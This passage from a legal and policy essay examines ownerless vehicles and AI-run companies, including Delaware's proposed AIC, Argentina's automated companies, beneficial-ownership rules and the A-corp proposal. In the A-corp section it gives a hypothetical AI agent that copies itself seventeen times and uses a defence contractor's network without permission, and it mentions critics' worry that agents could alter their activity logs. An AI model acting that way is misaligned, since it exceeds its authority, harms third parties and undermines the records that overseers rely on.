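Founders have to give up their money before an ownerless vehicle can grow, and most people would rather spend it or leave it to their children. Those who do give it away usually want it to pay for something. Trammell cites a survey of donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence to do the most good. Of the 377 who answered a question about patience, 44% said they gave future benefits as much weight as present ones. These donors are unusually patient, but they still want their money to produce benefits.

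A few founders might not care that the vehicle pays nobody. They might want a permanent memorial or enjoy the technical challenge, as Bayern expected some programmers to do. Others could create an ownerless vehicle accidentally by losing the keys to a wallet that a program can still use. One founder is enough, but a vehicle that starts with a smaller gift must survive longer before it is large enough to matter.

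Existing vehicles could also drift toward paying nobody. A foundation's board might give away a little less each year because a larger fund brings it more prestige. The board of a university or hospital could do the same, and there would be nobody with a claim to the money to object. This seems more likely than a wave of founders who want their money to benefit no one, because such boards already control a great deal of wealth.

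### Franklin's 200-year experiment

Benjamin Franklin showed how hard it is to make money compound for centuries. At his death in 1790, he left £1,000, about $4,400, to each of the cities of Boston and Philadelphia to lend to young married craftsmen at 5% interest. He calculated that each fund would grow to £131,000 in a hundred years. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the rest for another century. He expected each fund to reach £4,061,000 by then, which the city and its state would share.

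When the 200 years ended, Boston's fund held almost $5 million and Philadelphia's a little more than $2 million. Franklin's target was about $18 million at the exchange rate of his day. Leaving aside the money the cities took out halfway through, the funds had grown by roughly 3.5% and 3% a year, before inflation.

Some borrowers failed to repay their loans, and the traditional apprenticeships Franklin had in mind died out. Boston put much of its money with an insurance company, while Philadelphia went on making loans. A difference of half a percentage point in annual return left one fund with more than twice as much as the other. Both started with the same sum and rules, so their managers' decisions probably account for most of the difference.

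Both funds had a public purpose and a fixed end date, which gave the cities a reason to protect them. Even so, some of Franklin's descendants sued for Philadelphia's money in the 1890s, and lost. A vehicle with no purpose and no end date would have fewer defenders.

### Thellusson's will and the limits on accumulation

Peter Thellusson, a London merchant, alarmed Parliament with a much larger plan. He died in 1797 and left most of his fortune, around £600,000, in a trust that would pay nobody for decades. The trustees had to reinvest all the income until every son, grandson and great-grandson alive at his death had died. The money would then go to his senior male descendants. At 5% a year, £600,000 grows to more than £10 million in 59 years, and some people at the time predicted far larger sums.

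His family challenged the will and lost, because judges found that it broke no existing rule. Parliament responded with the Accumulations Act 1800, which generally allowed later trusts to accumulate income only during the founder's life, for 21 years after his death, or while certain beneficiaries were children.

The last of Thellusson's chosen descendants died in 1856. By then lawyers' fees and poor management had consumed most of the growth, and the heirs received a moderate fortune instead of the vast one Parliament had feared. The model's figure of 153 years assumes that an ownerless vehicle avoids such losses, although a fund with no living beneficiary is a tempting target for lawsuits.

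The American lawyer Jonathan Holdeen later tried to accumulate money for much longer. In the 1940s and 1950s he set up trusts meant to last 500 years or more and eventually pay for the government of Pennsylvania. At 4% a year, $1 million becomes more than $300 trillion in 500 years. In 1961 the New York Times reported that the federal government was fighting the trusts. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court struck down the accumulation in 1979, and the income went to a Unitarian church organisation that Holdeen had named.

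Governments have since relaxed many of the limits. Private trusts created in England and Wales since 2010 can accumulate income for as long as they last, normally up to 125 years. Charitable trusts there can usually accumulate income for only 21 years or the founder's lifetime, unless a court or the Charity Commission permits more. Many American states no longer set a fixed limit on how long a private trust may last or accumulate income, but their courts can still stop a charity from hoarding unreasonably, as Pennsylvania's did.

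These rules were written for trusts and do not stop a company from retaining its profits forever. The United States has a 20% tax on companies that hoard earnings to save their shareholders income tax, but it probably would not apply to a company with no shareholders.

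## How competition between jurisdictions shapes the law

Parliament could stop people from copying Thellusson's will because English founders had to use English law. Founders today can often choose the law of another state or country without leaving home. Some jurisdictions try to attract company registrations by offering the rules founders want, a practice lawyers call charter competition. In 2018 LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, argued that this competition makes it almost impossible for any government to keep software from controlling companies.

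He calls such a company an "algorithmic entity". A program makes all its decisions, and the person who set it up can no longer modify the program. Mike's software-run pizza place would not qualify because Mike can switch the software off, and neither would a charity without members, because people sit on its board.

### LoPucki's four premises

LoPucki's first premise is that software can lawfully have exclusive control of most types of legal entity in most countries, not just American LLCs. He doubts Bayern's claim that an LLC can last without members, so he relies on Bayern's pair of LLCs that are each other's only members. "Most countries" seems too strong, because German, Swiss and British companies must all have a human director. But LoPucki needs only a few jurisdictions to allow software control if founders can choose among them.

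The second premise is that companies can choose where to register and can move their registration later. A company can register in one place and operate in another, usually after filing a form and paying a fee. If Ohio banned companies without human managers, a software-run company registered there could re-register in another state and keep the same customers.

Third, governments do not know who controls the companies they register. When LoPucki wrote, most American states did not ask for the owners' names, so a state that banned software-run companies would have had trouble finding them. He thought a disclosure bill then before Congress had little chance of passing. Congress passed such a law in 2021, though the Treasury exempted American companies from it in 2025.

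The last premise is that competition between jurisdictions prevents governments from fixing these problems. Registrations supplied more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue in 2005. *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), from the Canadian law firm Fasken, puts the current figure at more than $2 billion a year, or about a third of the state's revenue. A state that tightens its rules risks losing that money to one that doesn't. LoPucki expects this competition to end in "no meaningful regulation at all".

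This argument is much more convincing for Delaware than for the United States as a whole. LoPucki himself cites legal scholar Roberta Romano's point that registration fees are a trivial part of a national budget. Congress could impose one rule on all fifty states without worrying about the lost fees. Foreign governments would continue to compete, but an American company that moved abroad to escape the rule would still need American banks and customers.

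### What a company's home law covers

The second premise depends on the internal-affairs rule, under which the law of the state where a company is registered governs relations among the company, its owners and its managers. In a 2005 case, Examen, a company based in California but registered in Delaware, wanted to merge with another company, and one investor held most of a special class of Examen's shares. California law would have given that class a separate vote, which the investor could have used to block the merger, but Delaware law did not. Delaware's Supreme Court applied Delaware law and ruled against the investor.

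The rule makes sense because a company with shareholders in fifty states cannot count their votes in fifty different ways. But the rule has limits. If the company's delivery van hits someone in Ohio, an Ohio court will normally apply Ohio law to the injury. The company must also follow Ohio's tax and employment laws for its business there.

Defenders of charter competition often argue that it affects only shareholders and managers, who chose to take part. LoPucki answers that a company's home law also determines who may control it and how much the public can learn about it. A supplier in Ohio might deal for years with a software-run company chartered in another state, without having agreed to that state's rules or knowing that no person was in charge.

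In the 1990s a Danish couple registered a company called Centros in England, where they did not have to put up Denmark's minimum capital, and then tried to do business only in Denmark. The European Court of Justice ruled in 1999 that Denmark could not refuse to register their branch. Many German businesses also began using English companies. In 2008 Germany responded by creating a version of the GmbH that founders can start with one euro.

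### How the LLC spread

The history of the LLC is a useful test of LoPucki's argument. Wyoming passed the first American LLC statute in 1977 at the request of the oil company Hamilton Brothers. Florida followed in 1982, but no other state did for several years, because nobody knew how the IRS would tax an LLC. In 1988 the IRS ruled that it would treat a Wyoming LLC as a partnership, so the owners would pay tax on the profits but the company would not. By 1996 every state had an LLC statute.

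Many of the early LLC statutes required two members, since a partnership needs at least two partners. In 1997 the IRS began letting most LLCs, including those with one owner, choose their tax treatment. The states that still required a second member dropped the requirement within a few years.

States can therefore copy a popular legal form very quickly and reduce the number of people it needs. But in both cases they mostly waited for a federal agency to act. The IRS could also slow the spread of companies without people, for example by enforcing its rule that applications for a tax number must name a natural person.

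### Trusts without a time limit

Trust law provides better evidence of how much money moves. Under the traditional rule against perpetuities, a private trust could generally tie up property only until 21 years after the death of someone alive when it began. South Dakota abolished the rule in 1983, Delaware abolished it for most property in 1995, and other states followed.

A 1986 federal tax created much of the demand for perpetual trusts. It applied to gifts that skipped a generation, but each donor could put $1 million into a trust free of the tax for as long as the trust lasted. A trust that never ended could therefore avoid the tax forever. A family in New York could usually have its trust governed by South Dakota law by hiring a trust company in South Dakota.

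In a 2005 article, *Jurisdictional Competition for Trust Funds*, the legal scholars Robert Sitkoff and Max Schanzenbach compared states that abolished the rule against perpetuities with states that kept it, using reports that banks and trust companies filed with federal regulators from 1985 to 2003. Abolition raised a state's reported trust assets by about 20%, or $6 billion, on average. They estimated that roughly $100 billion had moved in total. States that abolished the rule but taxed the income of out-of-state trusts had no visible gain.

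This strongly supports LoPucki's second premise, since it shows that wealthy families will move assets to get the law they want. The finding about taxes also suggests that a state can compete without collecting much money. The states that attracted trusts did not tax the trusts' income, but their lawyers and trust companies earned fees and had a reason to lobby for the change.

However, these families wanted trusts that would support their descendants for as long as possible. They paid to remove a time limit, and the trusts still had beneficiaries. States will have a similar reason to stop requiring human owners or managers only if enough paying customers want that.

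### Who would want an algorithmic entity

LoPucki suggests three reasons to start one. The first is terrorism. The second is to benefit someone, perhaps the founder. A program could send him its spare cash, promote his products, harass his opponents or post favourable reviews of his business. The third is to change the world in some way the founder cares about, for good or ill.

A founder with the second motive wants the entity to serve a person, so it would resemble the trust that maintains a country house for the founder's grandchildren. The third motive could produce an entity that benefits nobody in particular. LoPucki points out that charities often ignore their donors' instructions, and that a donor might trust a program more. This is plausible, but a donor can already use a purpose trust with an enforcer, and most donors would probably want a person to deal with anything the program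 wasn't designed to handle.

Cost is a much smaller obstacle than in 2018, when LoPucki estimated that a computer able to run a modified copy of IBM's Watson might cost $500,000 to $1 million. A founder can now rent access to a far more capable model.

### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

Delaware set up an AI Commission in 2024, and a subcommittee later began planning a trial of companies run by AI agents. Senator Stephanie Hansen said the trial would put Delaware "ahead of other states", according to Delaware News, a state government website. The resulting draft bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), dates from 2 June.

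The bill would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC. An AI agent manages the company day to day and must record each of its actions. A single member owns the company, receives its profits and can close it at any time. If the company loses its AI agent, the member must appoint another within 30 days and run the business in the meantime.

The member has more power than some descriptions of the proposal suggest. Under the draft, only the member can start a lawsuit to enforce the AIC's rights, although Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) write in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* that an AIC can sue at its agent's direction. The member can also change the agent's abilities and training, and owes the duties of loyalty and care that directors normally owe to their company.

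| | Ordinary Delaware LLC | Proposed AIC |
|---|---|---|
| Members | One or more | Exactly one |
| If the last member leaves | 90 days to continue with a new member, or another period set by the agreement | It dissolves, and the agreement cannot change this |
| Manager | The members, or a person or company they choose | An AI agent |
| Minimum capital | None | An amount the Secretary of State sets |
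| Customers | Anyone | During the trial, only companies and other entities |
| Duration | No limit | A test of up to 24 months |

The rule about the last member matters most here, because it would stop a founder from using Bayern's four-step method on an AIC.

The trial would take place in a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which companies test something under supervision and may get exemptions from some rules. A committee of ten voting members, chaired by the Secretary of State, would decide who could take part. Applicants would have to swear that they could shut their AI agent down. An AIC would have to tell its business partners that the test was temporary and that the state did not endorse it. It could not be a bank or sell to individuals, so it could not run a shop like Luna's.

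The sandbox would close 30 months after it opened, and the whole law would expire 36 months after its enactment unless the legislature extended it.

### Whether the member must be human

The draft allows a person or a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or LLC to be an AIC's member. During the trial, however, only entities can apply, so a person who wants to own an AIC must do so through one.

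No clause requires that company to have a human owner. A nonprofit corporation without members appears to qualify, since it is a Delaware corporation. A purpose trust probably could not be the member itself, because the only trusts the draft lists are statutory trusts, which are a registered business form. But the trust could own an LLC that served as the member. Either way, the AIC's profits could go to an entity on which no human has a residual claim.

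Under the draft, an applicant must name an individual as its contact with the committee, and the member must have a human representative, but neither person needs to own anything.

One AIC cannot be a member of another, which rules out a direct version of Bayern's pair. A founder might still pair an AIC with an ordinary LLC. The founder would make the LLC the AIC's member, add the AIC as a member of the LLC, and then leave the LLC. The AIC would then be the LLC's only member, and the two companies would own each other. This seems to comply with the wording of the rule, but the committee could refuse the application or shut the test down.

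A founder could also try to use a memberless LLC as the AIC's only member. If a court then decided that the LLC had dissolved, the AIC would lose that member and dissolve too. The AIC's survival would therefore depend on courts accepting Bayern's reading of the LLC statute.

### The liability shield

The member does not have to pay the AIC's debts. If the AIC had enough capital at the time, the member is also not responsible for its actions merely because it was the member's agent or instrument. The member loses this protection by using the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of the law, or by letting it do business that the member knew or should have known was outside its stated purpose. A violation also counts as wilful if the person should have known that the law prohibited the conduct.

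It can be hard to prove what a program knew or intended. The draft therefore presumes that an AI agent knows whatever it can work out from its data and training, and that it intends any result a sensible person would have foreseen.

The capital rules make the member's protection from liability less certain than it looks. The AIC's assets must exceed its debts by a minimum amount, and the member must add money when needed to keep that margin. Suppose the minimum is $100,000 and an AIC with $300,000 in cash is ordered to pay $1 million in damages. The member would have to add more than $800,000 to restore the margin. The draft lets creditors enforce this duty, but it also frees the member from liability for the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". A court would have to decide which clause prevailed.

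Even if the creditors won, they might not collect much, because the member in the trial is itself a company whose owners normally have limited liability too. Applicants must prove at the start that they have adequate capital, but if the member has only $50,000 left when creditors make their claim, they can take only that much from it.

### Would the business otherwise go offshore?

Nay founded Norm Ai, a company that turns laws and regulations into software, and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. They argue that AI-run business is already possible and that it will move offshore, beyond the reach of any court, unless the United States gives it a legal home.

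Their own article weakens this argument. Nay argued in 2023 that the law of several states does not clearly prevent an AI agent from running a company without a human in charge. If he is right, someone who wants such a company can already form one as an ordinary American LLC. People who want to hide from the courts are also unlikely to apply to a committee that includes the state's Attorney General. The trial could still produce useful information about how AI agents behave in business, but it would come from the most cooperative companies.

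David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the AIC "a solution in search of a problem", according to WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*. Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia objected that Delaware had no overall plan for the harm such companies might cause. Patibanda-Sanchez replied that the aim was to define who is liable, not to shield anyone. The law professor Andrew Baker predicted "an overly generous liability shield" without a good policy reason in TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*.

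Fasken also reports the objection that damages are only one deterrent to wrongdoing. Managers also worry about their jobs, their reputations and prison, and some are restrained by conscience. An AIC's member might share some of these worries but would be much further from the decisions. Critics also ask how regulators could rely on an AIC's activity logs if the agent could alter them.

Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, told WHYY that it would be irresponsible for Delaware, the leading state for company formation, to ignore AI-run companies. This is a good reason to study them, but not necessarily to offer their owners more protection.

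Competition is clearly part of the motive. Texas and Nevada have drawn several well-known companies away from Delaware, and Fasken reports that the Secretary of State has mentioned the money AICs could bring in. The trial itself would bring in very little. At the proposed tax of $1,000 a year, even 20,000 AICs would raise only $20 million, about 1% of what Delaware already collects from companies. The attraction is the chance to become the usual home for such companies if they ever become common.

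The official who would oversee the trial and the founder of the firm developing the framework wrote the proposal, according to The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*. Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026) reports that the state paid Nay's company $10,000 for consulting in September.

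### The inquiry in Congress

On 26 October James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House oversight committee, asked Governor Matt Meyer of Delaware to provide all the state's documents on the AIC by 9 November. Comer wrote that he was concerned the proposal could protect "powerful AI companies and their investors" from responsibility for reckless acts. Meyer dismissed the timing as political, since the midterm elections were days away.

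The letter matters because Congress can do what LoPucki thinks no competing state can. Frank Burns, a Democratic state representative who expects the liability shield to encourage riskier AI models, told Delaware Public Media that a federal takeover of corporate law "could kill the franchise", meaning Delaware's registration business. If other legislators share that fear, Delaware has a financial reason for restraint. WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency* suggests that Congress may be considering limits on what states can do, though a letter requesting documents is still far from a federal law.

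Hansen had praised the plan for putting Delaware ahead, but she has since told WHYY that recent incidents involving AI agents give her "a lot of pause". In October the AI Commission still had questions about the draft and had not sent it to the governor or the legislature. At the end of November the draft was waiting for the legislative session that begins in January 2027. It needs the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house because it includes a tax.

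### Argentina's "non-human corporations"

In a Financial Times article in June 2026, President Javier Milei announced a more radical bill, which would create "non-human corporations" run by AI. According to Mint's summary, these companies would pay low taxes and set their own rules, and they could have human shareholders but would not need any.

The bill is far more ordinary. It lets any existing type of company call itself "automated" if it uses algorithms or AI agents and needs no staff for its normal operations. The company must put the word "automated" in its name and pay for any damage its systems cause. Infobae's *Nueva ley de sociedades comerciales* (2026) explains that the company's members must still be people or legal entities, and that the AI does not become a legal person. Diego Duprat, a co-author of the bill, told CNA that automated companies already exist in some forms, such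 as supermarkets without cashiers.

Reports differ on whether the original bill required a human in charge. Lawyers told CNA in July that an automated company would need a human administrator to oversee it. But iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* cites researchers at the University of Buenos Aires who read the original text as allowing boards composed only of AI agents.

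Ybarra (2026) reports in *Senado* that the Senate resumed committee work on the bill on 11 August. That month Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party in the Senate, announced that the party would amend the bill to require responsible humans in automated companies.

The bill also gives DAOs a legal form that requires only one person, a registered legal representative, to take part in running the DAO. But the DAO must identify its token holders. The former president of a bitcoin association doubted that many DAOs would accept this, because their users value anonymity. The government replied that anonymous DAOs could continue outside the law but would not get its benefits.

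Argentina is openly competing for business. Ámbito's *La sociedad automatizada es lo que Argentina necesita* complains that automated companies now register in Delaware, Singapore or Switzerland. La Gaceta's *Milei busca regular las empresas de IA y blockchain* reports that Argentina's bill would let companies use foreign law and foreign courts. But a government spokesperson told CNA in July that no company had committed to investing because of the bill. One lawyer had received more than a dozen inquiries, which shows some interest but not much demand. In early October the bill was still in the Senate.

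### Has competition removed the human?

Competition has so far weakened the requirement for human managers more than the requirement for owners. Delaware's draft would put an AI agent in charge but keep a member who receives the profits and can close the company. Argentina's senators are moving back toward human managers. Neither place has offered a company that can exist without members, even though both want to attract AI businesses.

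This does not fit LoPucki's prediction of a race to no regulation. An AIC would face stricter rules than an LLC on capital, records and customers. But the AIC would not replace the LLC, so a founder who disliked those rules could still try Bayern's method. The Delaware draft also protects an owner's position without ensuring that the owner is human or is owned by a human.

The restrictions might not last either. States dropped the time limit on trusts and the requirement that LLCs have a second member once there was enough demand. If Delaware's trial goes ahead, the legislature will have to decide within three years whether to let the law expire, and Texas or Nevada could offer a looser version in the meantime. If a state removed the ban on one AIC owning another and the rule that an AIC without a member dissolves, founders could create a company with no human owner without relying on Bayern's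 disputed reading of the LLC statutes.

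## Rules that require a human behind the assets

Even if a state agreed to register a company without an owner, the founder would still have to deal with banks, tax offices and foreign registries, most of which ask for the name of a person. Governments wrote many of the rules requiring a name to catch criminals who hide behind companies, and these rules work less well when a company has no person behind it.

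### How a bank looks for a beneficial owner

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standard against money laundering. It defines a beneficial owner as the natural person who ultimately owns or controls a customer, so a company cannot be one. Because control is enough, a beneficial owner may have no right to any of the customer's money.

A bank that follows the standard checks a company in three steps:

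1. It looks for people with a controlling ownership interest. The EU's usual threshold is 25%, including shares held through other companies.
2. If it finds nobody, it looks for people who control the company in some other way, such as through a right to appoint the directors.
3. If it still finds nobody, it identifies the senior managing official, who is usually the chief executive.

The second step identifies people whose financial stake is small, such as someone at the top of a pyramid of companies who can choose every board but is entitled to little of the profit.

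Ordinary companies often reach the third step. If five friends each own 20% of a restaurant and none of them controls it, the bank records the manager. An entry that gives only a manager's name is therefore poor evidence that a company has no human owner, and counting such entries would not measure migration.

Under the current EU directive, a company that cannot find a beneficial owner registers its senior manager as one. A regulation that applies from July 2027 will instead require the company to say that it found no beneficial owner, explain why, and list its senior managers separately. This will stop companies from listing managers as owners by default, but the restaurant and a truly ownerless company could still file the same statement.

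### What a memberless company would file

A founder could set up Bayern's LLC in Delaware, give up her right to payouts and leave without the state ever knowing that she owned it. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib point out in *How to Count AIs* (2026) that Delaware and Wyoming require little more from a new LLC than its name and the details of a registered agent, who receives its legal papers.

The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 was meant to fill this gap. It required most small companies to tell the US Treasury who owned at least 25% of them or had substantial control over them. The Treasury expected about 32 million companies to report, but in March 2025 it exempted every company formed in the United States. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) lists the act among the reforms that have partly answered LoPucki's concerns about software-run companies, but because of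 the exemption, the act no longer does so for the American LLCs that LoPucki and Bayern wrote about.

The act still covers companies formed abroad that register to do business in a US state, but they no longer have to report beneficial owners who are Americans. If a memberless Caribbean company with an American as its only manager registered in Florida, it would have to file a report but could leave her out. New York's disclosure law for LLCs, in force since January 2026, uses the federal definitions and is similarly narrow.

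The IRS also requires the company to name a natural person as its responsible party and to report any change within 60 days. Once the founder gives up control, she is no longer the correct person to name, but the IRS relies mostly on the company to report the change.

Banks are the more serious obstacle. An American bank must generally identify anyone who owns at least 25% of a company and one person with significant responsibility for managing it. The LLC can truthfully say that it has no such owners, but it must also name a manager, and it has none. A European bank would have the same problem at the third step, when it looks for a manager. Under FATF's standard, a bank that cannot complete its checks should not open the account.

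The company could get around this by hiring a manager. She would need some real authority but not a share of the profits, and the operating agreement could let the software replace her. The bank would then have a human contact, but the company would still have no human owner. A company that used only a crypto wallet might not need a manager.

The bank's second step is more useful against founders who only pretend to leave. If the founder can still rewrite the program or choose its replacement, she controls the company and should appear as its beneficial owner. But the bank cannot see that power in the company's papers, so someone has to disclose it.

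### What a purpose trust would file

The rules for trusts use no ownership threshold. The FATF standard requires identifying a trust's founder, its trustees, any protector who supervises them, its beneficiaries, and anyone else with ultimate control. If the trustee is a company, the people behind that company must also be identified. An enforcer would normally be included too.

A purpose trust can have several beneficial owners and no beneficiaries. Its entry in an ownership register might list a retired founder, the enforcer and the two shareholders of a trust company, none of whom has a right to the trust's money. The list helps police decide whom to question, but it would mislead anyone trying to find out who receives what is left after the trust meets its obligations.

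| Who asks | Memberless LLC formed in Delaware | American purpose trust |
|---|---|---|
| US Treasury's ownership register | Nothing | Nothing |
| IRS, for a tax number | A natural person who controls the company | A natural person responsible for the trust |
| American bank | One person with significant responsibility for managing it | Usually the trustee |
| European bank | The senior manager, if there is one | The founder, the trustee, any enforcer and anyone else in control |

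Most American trusts would not have had to report to the Treasury's register even before 2025, because founders usually create them without filing anything with a state. If such a trust owns at least 25% of a company, the American banking rule treats the trustee as the beneficial owner, even though the trustee is not allowed to keep the profits.

### Rules that a director be human

Every director of a Delaware corporation must be a natural person, and the Model Business Corporation Act has the same rule. Britain requires only one human director and allows the others to be companies. American LLCs and British LLPs need no human directors.

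Fagan identifies a possible gap in the rule that a corporation's directors must be human. Under the Model Act, shareholders can unanimously agree to do without a board and take over its powers. If the shareholder is a company, Fagan expects it to have human managers. But if the only shareholder were one of Bayern's memberless LLCs, it would have no human managers. A court might refuse to let an LLC of doubtful validity replace a whole board, but it would need a reason other than the wording of the rule.

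Fagan also considers a general partnership whose two partners agree to follow a program's decisions and then leave. He thinks this is less likely to work than an LLC because partnerships have historically needed at least two partners.

Where the rule applies, directors may have less to do as software improves. American courts let directors rely on subordinates they have good reason to trust. Fagan argues that if software became better than human specialists at preparing tax returns, the directors of a tax business could meet their duties by ensuring it stayed better, perhaps just by keeping it up to date. He cites the legal scholar Katja Langenbucher for the view that boards must keep some discretion to overrule an AI system. Even on her view, a director could lawfully accept nearly everything the system proposed.

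Requiring every company to have a human director gives the company someone who can refuse an order and who risks personal liability for breaking the law, but it doesn't affect who gets the money. Denmark's industrial foundations all have human boards, and so does almost every charity. A country with this rule could still see more and more of its assets pass to vehicles without human beneficiaries.

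### Laws that deny personhood to AI

At least nine American state legislatures have considered or passed laws against AI personhood, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Idaho and Utah have enacted such laws, and North Dakota did so in 2023.

Idaho's law denies personhood to AI, animals, natural features and inanimate objects. Utah's law forbids government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for a similar list of things. North Dakota's law excludes AI from the state's general definition of "person", which still includes organisations such as companies.

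| State | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Idaho, North Dakota, Utah | In force |
| Tennessee | Passed by the legislature in April, though The Regulatory Review still listed it as pending in June |
| Oklahoma | Passed by the House, 94 to 2, in March |
| Ohio, South Carolina, Washington, Missouri | Pending in June |

JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) reports the Tennessee vote, and also that Oklahoma's bill received a favourable committee recommendation after it left the House.

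Cody Maynard, who introduced the Oklahoma bill, wants to stop companies from blaming their AI systems. In Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026), he gives the example of a self-driving car that crashes. If the car's software were a legal person, the company might argue that the software should pay.

A ban on AI personhood prevents that argument, but a company can limit its losses without making it. It can put its cars in a subsidiary with little money, and the subsidiary, which is already a legal person, will owe any damages. The ban also does not cover Bayern's LLC, because the legal person is the company and not its software.

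Ohio's House Bill 469 would go further. It would bar AI systems from owning property, managing bank accounts or serving as company executives, and would make human owners or developers responsible for any harm, according to Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems*. The bill as introduced also attributes assets associated with an AI system to the people or organisations responsible for it.

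The ban on executives comes closest to covering a company that software governs but does not own. Bayern could answer that his LLC has no executive, only an agreement that adopts a program's output. That argument seems strained if the program hires staff, signs leases and sets prices, and an Ohio judge could reasonably treat the program as a manager. But if the LLC was formed in another state, that state's law would normally decide who may manage it.

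The rule about bank accounts would be harder to avoid, because Ohio could apply it to accounts in Ohio no matter where the company was formed. It would also affect many businesses that people own. Mike could no longer let software pay his flour supplier from the pizza place's account, even though he kept all the profit and could switch the software off.

The attribution rule might fail for a different reason. "Organisations" presumably includes LLCs, so the assets of a software-run LLC could be attributed to the LLC itself. To guarantee a human owner, the bill would have to require tracing ownership until it reached a person, and nobody in Ohio has proposed a rule for ownership chains that never reach one.

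### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues would let AI systems run companies as long as identifiable people own them. They call such a company an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp.

In one example, a person asks an AI agent to speed up her home internet. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and consults systems run by several other companies. Three months later, FBI agents tell her that her home has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, and nobody can establish which one made the decision.

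An A-corp would tie each action to an owner as follows:

1. The owner registers the A-corp in a public registry and gives its master key, a secret code that works as a signature, to an AI manager.
2. The manager issues limited permissions, called tokens, to other agents. One token might let an agent read network settings, while another allows purchases up to $100.
3. When an agent acts for the A-corp, it presents its token, and the bank or supplier checks it against the registry.
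4. If something goes wrong, investigators trace the token back to the master key, the A-corp and the people who own it.

An action taken with a valid token binds the A-corp, even if a rogue copy took it. Without a token, an agent cannot act for the A-corp. Any change of ownership would take effect only once the registry recorded it.

The owners would have limited liability by default. Courts could make them pay more than they had invested if, for example, they had given the A-corp too little money, mixed its money with their own or ordered the wrongdoing themselves. Arbel and colleagues are willing to expand the owners' liability if this proves inadequate.

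The A-corp proposal rejects purely voluntary registration because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never had a chance to check its credentials, and someone buying illegal goods would rather not check. It would eventually require AI agents that take significant actions to work through an A-corp, and require businesses to verify them. Without such a law, a founder who wanted no human owner could ignore the A-corp and form an LLC.

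Even a compulsory registry could list owners in name only. A founder might pay someone $500 a year to appear as the owner and sign a contract never to take any profits. Investigators would have someone to visit, but that person would have no real claim to the money. Arbel and colleagues would also need a rule against such contracts.

Arbel and colleagues also want the A-corp to let the law influence AI managers directly, because people cannot supervise every decision. This second purpose conflicts with the owner's claim. An AI system needs money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, so they expect a manager to avoid lawsuits that would cost the A-corp its assets. They also expect it to give broad permissions only to agents that share its goals. A-corps that chose badly would run out of money and close.

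This incentive works only if the AI manager can use the assets later. Suppose an A-corp earns $1 million a year and its owner withdraws everything each December. In January the manager has very little to lose from a lawsuit. If the owner instead promises to leave the money in the A-corp for the manager's projects, the manager has a reason to be careful, but the owner's claim is worth less. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an owner could take all the assets and close the A-corp. They suggest that owners might pay AI managers a kind of salary by letting them spend some of the money on their own goals.

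### A human-controlled parent company

Brensing proposes using two companies instead of a new legal form. An AI system would run the operating company from day to day, making its contracts and managing its assets. A holding company, controlled by one person, would own the operating company, act as its director, and could veto decisions or shut it down.

He suggests Cyprus or Malta, where a company can be another company's director. A pilot is under development in Cyprus. Under EU law, the person at the top would normally count as the operating company's beneficial owner, so the structure should satisfy a bank more easily than a memberless LLC.

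Brensing's plan is unusual for a structure with a human owner because the holding company would receive no dividend. Half of the profits would pay for research, legal work and political advocacy on AI governance, including possible recognition of artificial entities. The operating company would keep the other half to expand and stay in business. If it closed, its remaining assets would also go to the stated purpose.

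If these rules hold, no human has the residual claim, and the operating company is an ownerless vehicle with a human in control. In this respect it resembles a Danish foundation more than a family firm. But the rules would be in the company's articles, which its only shareholder, the holding company, could normally amend. After ten years of keeping €500,000 a year, the operating company would have €5 million, and the person at the top might be able to take it by changing the articles.

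Brensing wants amendments to require public documentation, a consultation period and an outside review, and he relies partly on the risk of damage to the controller's reputation. These safeguards are weaker than the public supervision of Danish foundations. Quarterly reports and annual audits would help outsiders notice that the money had gone, but they might not give anyone the right to recover it.

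The structure is more convincing on control. Brensing lists events that would suspend the AI system's authority, including crimes, security breaches and unexplained departures from the company's purpose. The holding company would then take over. This works only if a person pays attention and is willing to use the veto, and Brensing provides no successor if she dies or loses interest.

He also answers the objection that companies would use AI personhood to avoid liability, which contributed to the failure of a 2017 European Parliament proposal for "electronic persons". In his design, the holding company remains ultimately liable. But a holding company can have very little money, and courts make the person behind it pay only in limited circumstances, such as when that person has used the structure to evade a legal duty.

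### AI systems that nobody owns

Fagan asks who should own AI systems that already exist. If a system has a clear connection to someone, he would apply accession, the rule that gives a newborn calf to the owner of the cow.

In Fagan's example, Parent, Inc. builds an AI system to search for gaps between existing patents. The system sets up a company and sells medical software based on what it finds. Fagan would give that company to Parent, because developers would invest less in building AI systems if they could lose the most valuable things those systems produced.

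When nobody can trace a system to its creator, he would base ownership on where it runs. If it runs on a private server that only one firm uses, that firm should own it. If it runs on rented cloud computers, the cloud provider has no better claim than anyone else, and the system should go to the first person who gains decrypted access to it. Lawmakers would have to change anti-hacking laws to allow this.

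A race to capture such systems could waste money. Two firms might each spend $40,000 trying to break into a system worth $100,000, and the loser would get nothing. If breaking in cost $150,000, nobody would try unless a government or charity offered a bounty of more than $50,000. Fagan accepts some waste to find an owner quickly, and he would also use bounties against malicious systems that are hard to locate.

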